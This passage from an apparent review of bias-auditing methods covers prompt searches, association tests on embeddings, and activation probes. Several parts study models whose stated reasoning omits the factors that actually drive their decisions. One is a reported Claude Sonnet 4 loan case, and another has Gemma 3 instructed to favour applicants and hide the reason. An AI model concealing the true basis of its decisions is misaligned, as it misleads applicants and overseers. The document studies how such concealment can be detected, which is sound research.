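A smaller example shows why this works. It has two versions and two pictures, and it uses the lowest value instead of the fourth-lowest. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 when the gender matches and 0.24 when it does not. If both pictures show men, the version "female doctor" has no good match, and the score is ((0.24 + 0.30)/2)/0.27 = 1.00. If one picture shows a woman, every version and picture has a good match, and the score rises to 0.30/0.27 = 1.11.

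The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best candidates:

1. The language model writes 15 prompts of up to eight words.
2. The program scores them and selects the five with the lowest scores.
3. The language model writes two variations of each, such as "a dentist in a clinic" for the doctor prompt, and adds five unrelated prompts.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 15, keeping a record of the lowest scores so far.

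Any large pool of random prompts will contain some with low scores, so Cohen and colleagues compared the search with the lowest score from the same number of random prompts. The search reached lower scores on all four generators they tested. They also showed people images from 40 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt from the search with a random one. A majority considered the images from the search's prompt less biased in only four pairs.

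Most of the biases that Cohen and colleagues found were not social, and usually concerned settings or nature. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always placed a dog on grass. When they told the language model to vary gender, race and age, they also found social biases, including a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists. An auditor interested in social bias therefore has to restrict the search, which makes it less open-ended.

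The language model's versions also serve as the baseline, so if none of them mentions a doctor in a wheelchair, the score cannot reflect the absence of such doctors. CLIP has its own gender biases, which could make some mismatches harder to detect.

### Finding factors that a language model does not mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for concepts instead of individual prompts. They looked for details in an application that change a language model's decision but that the model does not cite in the reasoning it writes before deciding. They call every such effect a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

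1. The program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts. A language model reads 30 applications, three from each cluster, and proposes concepts such as gender or writing style.
2. A second language model writes two versions of each application that differ in one concept. A third removes concepts whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, starting with 200 applications and roughly doubling the number at each stage.
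4. The program drops a concept if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30 percent of the pairs with different decisions, or if further testing is very unlikely to produce a significant result.
5. It reports a concept if the decisions differ significantly more often in one direction than in the other.

The last step uses McNemar's test, as in other experiments with paired prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for the many tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of concepts tested. With 80 concepts, the p-value for each must be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. The early stages have even stricter thresholds because the data are tested repeatedly as they accumulate. These controls limit the chance of any false finding to about 5 percent per run. Seven models and three tasks made 21 runs, so on average about one might contain a false finding.

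The tasks were choosing candidates to interview for a software job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students (1,500 synthetic applications). The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The search reported 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the size of each main effect in percentage points and the number of models that showed it.

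| Favoured version | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Fluent English | None reported | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | None reported |
| Formal tone | None reported | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | None reported |
| Spanish fluency | 1 model, 4.0 | None reported | None reported |

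No gender effect favoured men and no ethnic effect favoured the majority, which agrees with the reversal Gao and colleagues found in hiring decisions. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan, and neither excerpt gives ethnicity as a reason.

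The preference for Spanish could be a preference for any second language. In a follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. That suggests an ethnic or cultural association, but each comparison used only 200 résumés and none was significant after correction.

The search can miss the largest biases because it drops those that models mention. In one test, English proficiency changed hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but the search did not count it because the model cited it in 79 percent of the relevant responses. Grok had few reported biases partly because it often discussed demographics openly, which does not make its decisions fairer. Auditors should keep the concepts that a model cites and list them separately.

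Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason, and the search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. The search can still find only concepts that a language model proposes, so it is limited to a list, as methods with a fixed list are, although its list is much longer.

### Existence and prevalence

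A search for the worst prompts can show that a bias exists, but not how often users encounter it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate is an estimate for a particular distribution of prompts, so researchers have to specify that distribution before comparing rates.

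The overall share of men in the images users see is the sum of *q*(*s*)*b*(*s*) over all prompts, where *q*(*s*) is the share of requests that use prompt *s* and *b*(*s*) is the share of men in the images it produces. A search finds prompts with a high *b*(*s*) but does not measure *q*(*s*). If 1 percent of requests for a scientist included "with intense focus", the figures above would give an overall share of 0.99 × 65 + 0.01 × 95 = 65.3 percent, barely more than the 65 percent without the phrase.

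For some purposes, it is enough to show that prompts exposing bias exist. If a developer says that retraining has removed gender bias, a set of ordinary prompts that still produces 76 percent men refutes the claim, however rare those prompts are. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) distinguishes people who deliberately provoke harmful content from people who encounter it by accident, and says the accidental case is probably worse. An engineer in front of a computer screen is an ordinary request, so a user could encounter biased images of one by accident. But prompts found with a high *λ* are often less natural, and GPT-5 rated their plausibility at 2.60 on average, compared with 3.76 for prompts from the language model alone.

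A company could estimate how common these failures are by counting how often the trigger words appear in users' requests. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly recommends combining red teaming with field testing to see whether the failures occur in regular use.

Scores on test sets built by search need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues train a program to write questions that lead a model to make unsupported judgements about people in pictures, such as whether a man leaving a supermarket committed a crime. The correct answer is always that the picture is not enough to tell. A high error rate is partly a result of training the program to find questions that cause errors. The score also counts any "yes" or "no" as biased, even if the model gives the same answer for every ethnic group, so it does not by itself show that the model treats groups differently.

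### Why a found prompt needs a fresh sample

Choosing the most extreme results also exaggerates them. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts, generating ten images from each, and every prompt has a true rate of 50 percent men. The chance of getting at least nine men in ten images is 11/1,024, so about 11 prompts will appear to produce 90 percent men or more. The auditor could publish these as strong biases, but ten new images from each prompt would average about 50 percent men.

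The auditor must confirm the result on new images, because the search selected prompts whose original images were skewed partly by chance. If the auditor retests ten prompts, dividing the 5 percent threshold by ten gives 0.5 percent for each. With 40 new images per prompt, at least 30 would have to show men to rule out an even split at that threshold. The skew will usually be smaller in the retest but won't disappear, because some of the difference between prompts is real.

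The averages in Plitsis and colleagues' study largely avoid this problem, because the researchers generated images after the search and labelled them with a different classifier. Their individual examples are less reliable. For example, a medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67 percent of images with a stethoscope and 30 percent with a clipboard. With about ten images for each, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

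Selection can also exaggerate the effects in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. At typical sample sizes and thresholds, the search could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points, but the median reported effect was 3.1. A true effect of three points would often pass the test only when chance made it look larger. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. That argument applies to the number of biases, but strict thresholds tend to inflate the sizes of those reported.

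The researchers repeated some of the hiring tests on Gemma 3 12B with newly written variations. Four concepts they had reported as biases, with effects of 2.8 to 5.1 points, now had effects of 0.2 to 2.6 points, all in the original direction. The original results came from other models, so selection may explain only part of the drop. The retest used the same résumés, and a stricter test would use new ones.

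New images from the same prompt can confirm that the prompt produces a skew, but they can't show that a particular phrase causes it. To test the phrase "with intense focus", an auditor could take 50 new prompts about different jobs, write each with and without the phrase, and use the same seeds for both versions. People should label at least some of the images, because a classifier's errors could produce the same false skew in both the search and the retest.

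## Association tests on word, sentence and image embeddings

Association tests come from psychology and measure whether the embeddings of one group lie closer to one set of attributes than the embeddings of another group do. They differ from paired prompts and prompt searches, which compare what a model produces.

### From reaction times to word embeddings

In the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, a person sorts words as quickly as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Most people are slower after the swap, and psychologists treat the delay as a measure of how strongly the person links flowers with pleasantness. The same procedure works for names, faces and jobs.

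Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with distances between word embeddings. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives the formulas and word lists. The researchers used GloVe, a public set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe gives each word a single list of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

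Their Word Embedding Association Test needs two equal sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career and family words. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The association score of a name *w* is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words:

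*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size is the gap between the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the names:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / SD of *s* over *X* and *Y*

A small example has two numbers per word, with "office" at (1, 0) and "home" at (0, 1).

| Name | Embedding | Similarity to "office" | Similarity to "home" | Association score |
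|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Paul | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| Amy | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The male names average +0.44 and the female names −0.44, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.50, so *d* is about 1.76. The maximum *d* is 2, which occurs when all the male names share one score and all the female names share another.

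A large *d* may still be an accident of how the words lie in the space, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out. To check for this, the permutation test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as in the original grouping. Four names allow six groupings, and only the original gives a gap of 0.88, so the p-value is 1/6. Four names can't give a lower p-value, so the result can never be significant, however large *d* is. With eight names on each side, there are 12,870 groupings, and the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

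In GloVe embeddings, the link between men and careers had an effect size of 1.81, measured with eight male and eight female names. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (1.50), and White names were closer to them than Black names were (1.41). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested most of the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with job applications, and the White names were again closer to pleasant words.

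The analogy with the psychological test is loose. GloVe's effect size is about two and a half times the 0.72 found among people who took the career test online, but this ratio doesn't compare their levels of bias, because the human figure reflects variation between people and GloVe's reflects variation between words. The embedding result may not be "implicit" either, since openly sexist sentences and thoughtless ones both contribute to the same embeddings. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes the two kinds of bias.

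Some of the associations also match real statistics. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of the job title to female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of US workers in that job. Whether this counts as bias depends on the baseline used for comparison.

### Sentences in place of words

GloVe gives "Katie" the same embedding everywhere, but later language models compute a different one for each context. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore put the words into sentences that add very little meaning, such as "This is Katie," and applied the same formulas to the sentence embeddings. Some models produce one list of numbers per token, so the researchers reduced these to a single list, for example by averaging them or keeping the last.

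Researchers can use sentence embeddings to test stereotypes that depend on context. For example, one test compared women and men in the sentence "… is an engineer with superior technical skills" to see whether the embeddings of sentences about women were further from those of likeable traits. The evidence for that stereotype was weak. In a test of the link between men and careers, three of the older encoders had effect sizes of 1.63 to 1.74, while BERT, then among the most advanced, had an effect size of 0.08.

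May and colleagues warn that BERT's low scores on race and gender may reflect a test that works badly on BERT rather than progress, because BERT showed no significant preference for flowers over insects when they gave it single words. Some results were also inconsistent. Linking men with mathematics and women with art is nearly the same stereotype as linking men with science and women with art, yet BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for the first and 0.14 for the second. In another model, ELMo, three tests of racial bias used progressively smaller word sets, which should make significance harder to reach, but the p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

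May and colleagues suggest that the template sentences may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models. They conclude that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and calls the test ineffective for BERT, partly because it found nothing significant on four of six word sets after the researchers had tried to remove BERT's gender bias. That is weak evidence, since successful removal would produce the same result. The paper's more serious objection is that scores change erratically when the templates contain more context.

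### Images in place of words

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) compared embeddings of whole pictures, because a pixel has no meaning comparable to a word's. Abstract concepts were harder to represent, since an image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. They instead searched for concrete words that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, such as "sunset" and "morgue", and collected about five pictures per word, preferably with a plain background.

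Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained without labels on 1.2 million web images: iGPT, which generates pictures pixel by pixel, and SimCLRv2, which only produces embeddings. Of 15 biases documented in people, eight appeared in at least one model, although two of the eight came from an old and a modernised version of the same test, which linked Black people with weapons. They counted p-values below 0.1 as significant, a lenient threshold for 30 results, but all eight biases are also significant at 0.05 in at least one model. To check for false positives, they shuffled the flower and insect test 1,000 times, and 10.3 percent of the shuffled versions were significant at 0.1, about as many as expected by chance.

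The table compares three tests that all these studies ran. Positive numbers follow the human stereotype.

| Association | GloVe, words | BERT, sentences | iGPT, images | SimCLRv2, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, not insects, with pleasantness | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| White, not Black, people with pleasantness | 1.41 | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |
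| Men with careers, women with family | 1.81 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The race result for images depends heavily on the pictures used. The original test used only six faces per group, and with so few, an effect size has to reach roughly 1 to be significant at the 5 percent level. When Steed and Caliskan used 40 newly collected pictures per group, iGPT's score changed from −0.62 to 1.16 (p < 0.001). The larger sample explains the significance but probably not the whole change of sign, so the two sets of pictures may also have differed in something other than race, such as clothing or expression.

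### Word lists and rare names

A researcher who chooses the words can influence the result, perhaps unintentionally. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reduced this risk by taking every list from earlier psychological studies. Even so, for the names from the job application experiment, using a shorter and more recent list of pleasant and unpleasant words lowered the effect size from 1.50 to 1.28. The permutation test doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of words, because it regroups only the words already on the list.

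Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To measure the effect of the word and picture lists, they then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant items with ones that people had rated more systematically. The variance of the effect sizes fell by about a third in the text-only tests, but the average direction of each type of association stayed the same. A pattern across many tests is therefore more reliable than a single score, which can depend heavily on the choice of words.

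Another remedy is to let a program choose the test words. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method for generating the tests from the embedding itself and a list of names. It gives caste as an example of a bias that a human designer might miss, since an expert from the United States may not think to test Indian surnames. In a crowdsourced check, the associations the method found largely agreed with human stereotypes.

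Word frequency is harder to deal with. A model sees a rare name in few sentences, so it learns a less accurate embedding for that name, and names typical of a minority or of older people are often rarer. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped some Black names that were too rare in the web text, along with an equal number of randomly chosen White names. This kept the number of names equal but did not equalise the frequency of the remaining names.

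In Ghate and colleagues' tests of age, the models linked young people with pleasantness when given only text, but linked older people with it when given only images. The researchers suspect that the names associated with older people were too rare for the models to represent accurately. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because photographs also convey more about a person than names do. Repeating the text tests with names matched on frequency could help check this.

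### What remains after removing a gender direction

Subtracting the embedding of "she" from that of "he" gives a direction in the space that roughly corresponds to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this to reduce bias in 2016. They computed a gender direction *g*, of length 1, from ten pairs of this kind, and removed it from every word that is not gendered by definition:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*

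After the gender direction is removed from word embeddings, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", and a measure based on that direction detects no bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this method mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between these words.

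They took the 500 words originally most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others, where its accuracy was 88.9 percent, compared with 98.3 percent before. For a second method, which trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one number and then drops that number, the clusters matched for 85.6 percent of the words and the classifier's accuracy was 96.5 percent.

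The association test detected the remaining bias better than the gender direction did. Male and female names still differed significantly in their links to career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art. Gonen and Goldberg used names in all three tests because the two debiasing methods had handled words like "girl" and "brother" well, and a researcher who tested only those words might have concluded that the bias was gone.

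The clusters may partly reflect topic rather than gender. The words most associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp", and those most associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports terms would group together even without stereotypes about athletes. Gonen and Goldberg answer that discrimination can work this way, since a program that screens résumés can learn to prefer words typical of men without using "he" or "she". Hobbies played a similar role in the Singaporean résumés. Gonen and Goldberg's experiments show that such a program could recover the gender associations, but they do not show that any particular program would use them.

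### Effect sizes and differences in behaviour

The effect size measures how far apart the scores of two groups are relative to the spread of the scores. If all four association scores in the example with John and Amy were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.76. A value of 1.8 therefore doesn't mean that a model will treat men and women very differently. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the word test systematically overestimates bias.

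The raw difference in association can be very small even when *d* is large. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Flowers and insects differed by only 0.033 in their association with pleasantness, but *d* was 1.49. The difference between straight and gay people was also 0.033, with a *d* of 1.11. Careers and family differed by 0.026 in their association with men, but *d* was only 0.64 because the scores varied more from picture to picture.

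In a simple enough system, such a gap can pass directly into the output. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of each word. A review that mentions an actor with a White name would score higher than the same review with a Black name. Modern generators have many more steps between an embedding and an output.

The results also depend on which layer the embeddings come from. In iGPT, embeddings from a middle layer showed the biases, while those from the end of the network, where it predicts the next pixel, showed very little significant bias. Yet when Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT artificial portraits cropped below the neck and had it complete the bodies, 52.5 percent of the completions for female faces had a bikini or low-cut top. For male faces, 7.5 percent were shirtless or had a low-cut top, and 42.5 percent had a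 suit or other career clothing. The experiment used only ten faces, with eight completions each, but the difference is large enough to show that a model with a low association score can still produce biased pictures.

### When a separate encoder measures the output

The formulas require embeddings, so Wang and colleagues first had to convert each finished picture into one. They used the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which is not part of Stable Diffusion, and acknowledged that it might add its own biases.

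Suppose an auditor uses an image encoder to compare pictures of offices with portraits of men and women. The generator puts men and women in offices equally often, but the encoder was trained on web images in which most office workers were men, so it places every office picture 0.02 closer to the male portraits. The auditor wrongly concludes that the generator associates offices with men.

Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing pictures from a neutral prompt, such as a person focusing on a career, with pictures of men and of women doing the same thing. The office appears in both reference sets, so much of its effect on the similarity should cancel out. But if the generator shows the men at desks and the women with laptops at home, the encoder's similarity scores will again partly reflect the setting.

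Girrbach and colleagues list earlier findings of bias in CLIP related to gender, race, age, occupation and religion, most of them also based on cosine similarity. These biases vary between versions of CLIP. In the experiments by Ghate and colleagues, the training data made the largest difference. Versions trained on one heavily filtered dataset had effect sizes about 0.6 higher on average than versions trained on a dataset with most personal names removed, while the size and architecture of the model had no significant effect. Two auditors using different versions of CLIP could therefore reach different conclusions about the same pictures. The direction of the racial association also depended on whether the attributes were images or words. With people represented by images, the models on average associated pleasantness more with White people when the attributes were also images, but more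 with Black people when the attributes were words.

One safeguard is to test the encoder first on photographs whose content is known. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports such a test with 50 photographs per group. As expected, CLIP placed men closer than women to "beard", and it showed no significant difference between Latino and White people for "person". These results offer limited reassurance, because the test compares two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and, at this sample size, would miss differences smaller than about 0.27. "Person" is also an easy case. An auditor who wants to measure links with careers has to check the encoder on photographs of men and women at work.

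Wang and colleagues also showed 20 pictures for each concept to three students, whose answers agreed moderately with CLIP's scores (a rank correlation of 0.55). The students associated 75 percent of the science pictures and 30 percent of the art pictures with men, a wider gap than the one between careers and family (75 and 40 percent). In CLIP's scores, the gap was wider for careers and family, and the difference between science and art was not significant. With so few pictures, the order could be chance, but the students clearly saw a gap between science and art that barely appeared in CLIP's scores. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) averages CLIP's embeddings over the frames of a video, and also uses human judges to check the direction of its results.

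### Testing the encoder that reads the prompt

Besides scoring pictures, CLIP often helps to generate them. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is part of a CLIP model. If that encoder places "CEO" closer to men than to women, it passes the association to the image generator and may change the picture, whereas the same bias in the image encoder used for scoring changes only the score. Researchers can therefore test the text encoder for a possible cause of skewed pictures before generating any.

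*LightFair* (2025) measures bias in the text encoder and the denoising network separately. For 80 occupations, it measures how far the text embedding of the neutral prompt is from the average embedding of male pictures and from that of female pictures. The larger the difference between these two distances, the stronger the gender skew in 500 generated pictures of that occupation. For six occupations, it then compares the gender gap among text embeddings with the gap among picture embeddings. The gap was larger among picture embeddings, and *LightFair* concludes that the denoising network amplifies the text encoder's bias.

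That conclusion calls for some caution because CLIP also produced the picture embeddings. Similarities between two texts and between two pictures can also have different typical ranges, so a larger number need not mean a stronger association. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and reported amplification for most occupations. For "computer programmer", however, the score changed from −0.0039 in the text, slightly towards women, to 0.0186 in the pictures, towards men. This is a reversal rather than amplification, so either the denoising network or the image encoder added the association with men.

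*FAIRT2V* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing the text encoder's scores with the gender of the people in finished videos. Across 16 occupations, with 100 videos from a neutral prompt for each, it finds that stronger associations in the encoder go with larger gender shifts in the videos. It calls the text encoder's path into the generator the primary source of the bias, but a correlation cannot establish that, since the encoder and the denoising network may have learned the same stereotypes independently from similar data. *LightFair* has more direct evidence that the encoder contributes, because retraining the encoder to make the distances more equal led the same generator to produce less skewed pictures. Finding out how much the encoder contributes would require people to count the men and women in both sets of pictures, so that CLIP was not involved in measuring the result.

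## Reading social attributes from internal representations

An association test compares whole embeddings, so it gives a single score for everything that two groups of words or pictures have in common. Researchers can also search a model's activations for the part that carries one attribute, such as the gender of the person in a prompt. The main tools are linear probes, differences between average activations, and sparse autoencoders. Most of the studies use open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

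### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the gender of job applicants, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand sentences about applicants and label each one "woman" or "man".
2. Run each sentence through the model and save the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens. Each sentence becomes a list *h* of perhaps 4,000 numbers.
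3. Find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two labels as well as possible. The language model itself stays unchanged.
4. Test the probe on new sentences, then repeat the process for other layers.

The usual formula is logistic regression:

P(woman | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

For example, if two numbers represent each sentence, *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1 give a weighted sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. For more than two groups, the probe has one list of weights per group and turns the sums into probabilities as a language model does for tokens.

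Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Subtracting average activations

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for sentences that express a concept, averages those for sentences that express its opposite, and subtracts:

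*e* = mean of *h* over *R*⁺ − mean of *h* over *R*⁻

The result is a direction *e* in the model's latent space. The score of a new activation *h* is its component along *e*, *h* · *e* / |*e*|.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used this method in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* to find an "expertise" direction in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. *R*⁺ contained sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and *R*⁻ contained sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then gave the models 100 questions from each of 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and computed the score at the end of the phrase.

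The score mostly varied as a measure of expertise should. It was higher for users with a relevant profession than for those with an unrelated one, higher for adults than for children, and, except in Gemma 2 2B, higher for graduates. But race and income affected it too. In Gemma 2 2B, scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma 2 9B they were high for Hispanic, Black and low-income users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

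Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs underestimate bias. Their evidence for race and gender is weaker than that conclusion suggests. According to the caption of their main chart, there were no significant differences for either, although the caption may refer only to reading levels. Reading level is also only one feature of an answer, so the models could have treated users differently in other ways.

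The direction may capture more than expertise, because subtracting averages keeps everything that differs between the two sets of sentences, including confidence and tone. If the expert sentences sound more formal, a word like "Hispanic" could change the score because of the kind of text it usually appears in.

### Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

Probes and average differences can find only attributes for which the researcher has prepared examples. A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations. It is meant to deal with superposition, in which a model packs many concepts into fewer numbers, so that a single number responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the activations as a longer list that is mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild the original:

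*z* = TopK(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants to minimise the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|². Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the values in *z*. Each position in *z* is a feature, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

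Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, applied this to a small model they had trained on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. Each activation had 896 numbers, and the autoencoders rewrote it as 2,688 to 4,480 features, of which only 50 could be active at once. To label the features, Mahran and Simbeck used 665 short prompts marked with 11 concepts, such as marriage, class and female gender. A feature counted as a detector of a concept if it was active more often in prompts with the concept than in prompts without it.

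The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh of eight, but most were poor detectors. Average precision is 1 if a feature ranks every prompt with the concept above every prompt without it, and the mean for these features was only 0.22 to 0.27 in each layer. A name like "the marriage feature" is therefore often a loose description. The rebuilt activations also differed somewhat from the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.90, so the features could miss associations that were lost in rebuilding.

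Feature labels also depend on the texts used to interpret the features. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to blood vessels and dialysis.

### Probes for preference, race and framing

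An early probe study of chat models tried to find out what their activations contained when they refused to answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained a probe on harmless comparisons such as "What's more positive: sad or happy?" and then used it on comparisons such as Italy and Ethiopia. For two words *a* and *b*, the probability that *a* is preferred follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise contests:

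log(P / (1 − P)) = *θ* · (*h*ₐ − *h*_b)

Here *θ* is the list of weights learned from the harmless pairs. If the probe favours one group's words in far more than half of the pairs, Tang and colleagues count this as an implicit association. Across 13 language models, the probe made 27 percent fewer errors on the harmless tasks than the Word Embedding Association Test. In Mistral 7B, the probe favoured Europe over Africa, Christianity over Judaism and left-wing over right-wing politics, although the model declined to answer such questions.

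These models are now old, and the results are hard to interpret. The probe has to choose one word in each pair as more positive, even when "positive" has no clear meaning for those words. Country names also differ in how often they appear and in what kind of news. The significance test treats the pairs as independent, but they aren't. Ten European and ten African countries make 100 pairs, and one country with an unusual embedding affects ten of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

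Later studies have looked for the social group itself in a model's representations. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. On machine-written toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people, the probes identified the group about 75 percent of the time. To see what the probes had learned, Hu and colleagues compared the probe weights for each group with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. In Llama, the weights for Black people matched variants of "Black", but those for Latinos matched "Mundo" and "BORDER".

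They trained separate probes on real clinical notes, one set on explicit mentions of race and the other on indirect cues such as language or country of origin. With indirect cues, the weights for White patients matched words connected with Russia in all three models, such as "Russian" in Mistral and "Kremlin" in Llama. Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these data, so the probes were detecting a trait of this hospital's White patients rather than how the models represent White people in general.

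*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) examines whether activations also reflect the role that a demographic detail plays in a request. It uses 903 prompts that language models wrote about decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. The detail is incidental in some prompts, as in an administrative record, while others are worded to subtly imply that it is relevant to the decision. An invented example of the second type is a loan request that mentions an applicant's nationality just before the question of whether he is likely to stay in the country.

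The probes distinguished the two types with an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.82, and classifiers based on general-purpose text embeddings scored 0.71 to 0.72. The test prompts were generated independently of the training prompts, so the probes could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one generator. The result held for both Llama and Qwen models.

This is good evidence that the activations contain more information about the framing than word counts can capture, though the word-count score shows that much of the framing can be detected from vocabulary alone. Different language models may also write "subtle" framing in similar ways, so prompts written by people would be a harder test. The probes detect a property of the request, so the AUROC would be the same whether or not the model's output followed the framing.

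### Features that mix race with crime, and stereotypes with groups

Ahsan and Wallace looked for information about race in the sparse features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using discharge summaries of patients who had described themselves as Black or White. They took the highest value of each of about 16,000 features in each summary and trained a linear probe to predict race from these values. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases like "African American". On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

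The same feature also responded to cocaine use and, in both models, to incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Some of its other triggers were medical conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. The researchers could find the troubling associations by looking at the sparse features and reading the passages that activated them, whereas a probe alone would have given only a score.

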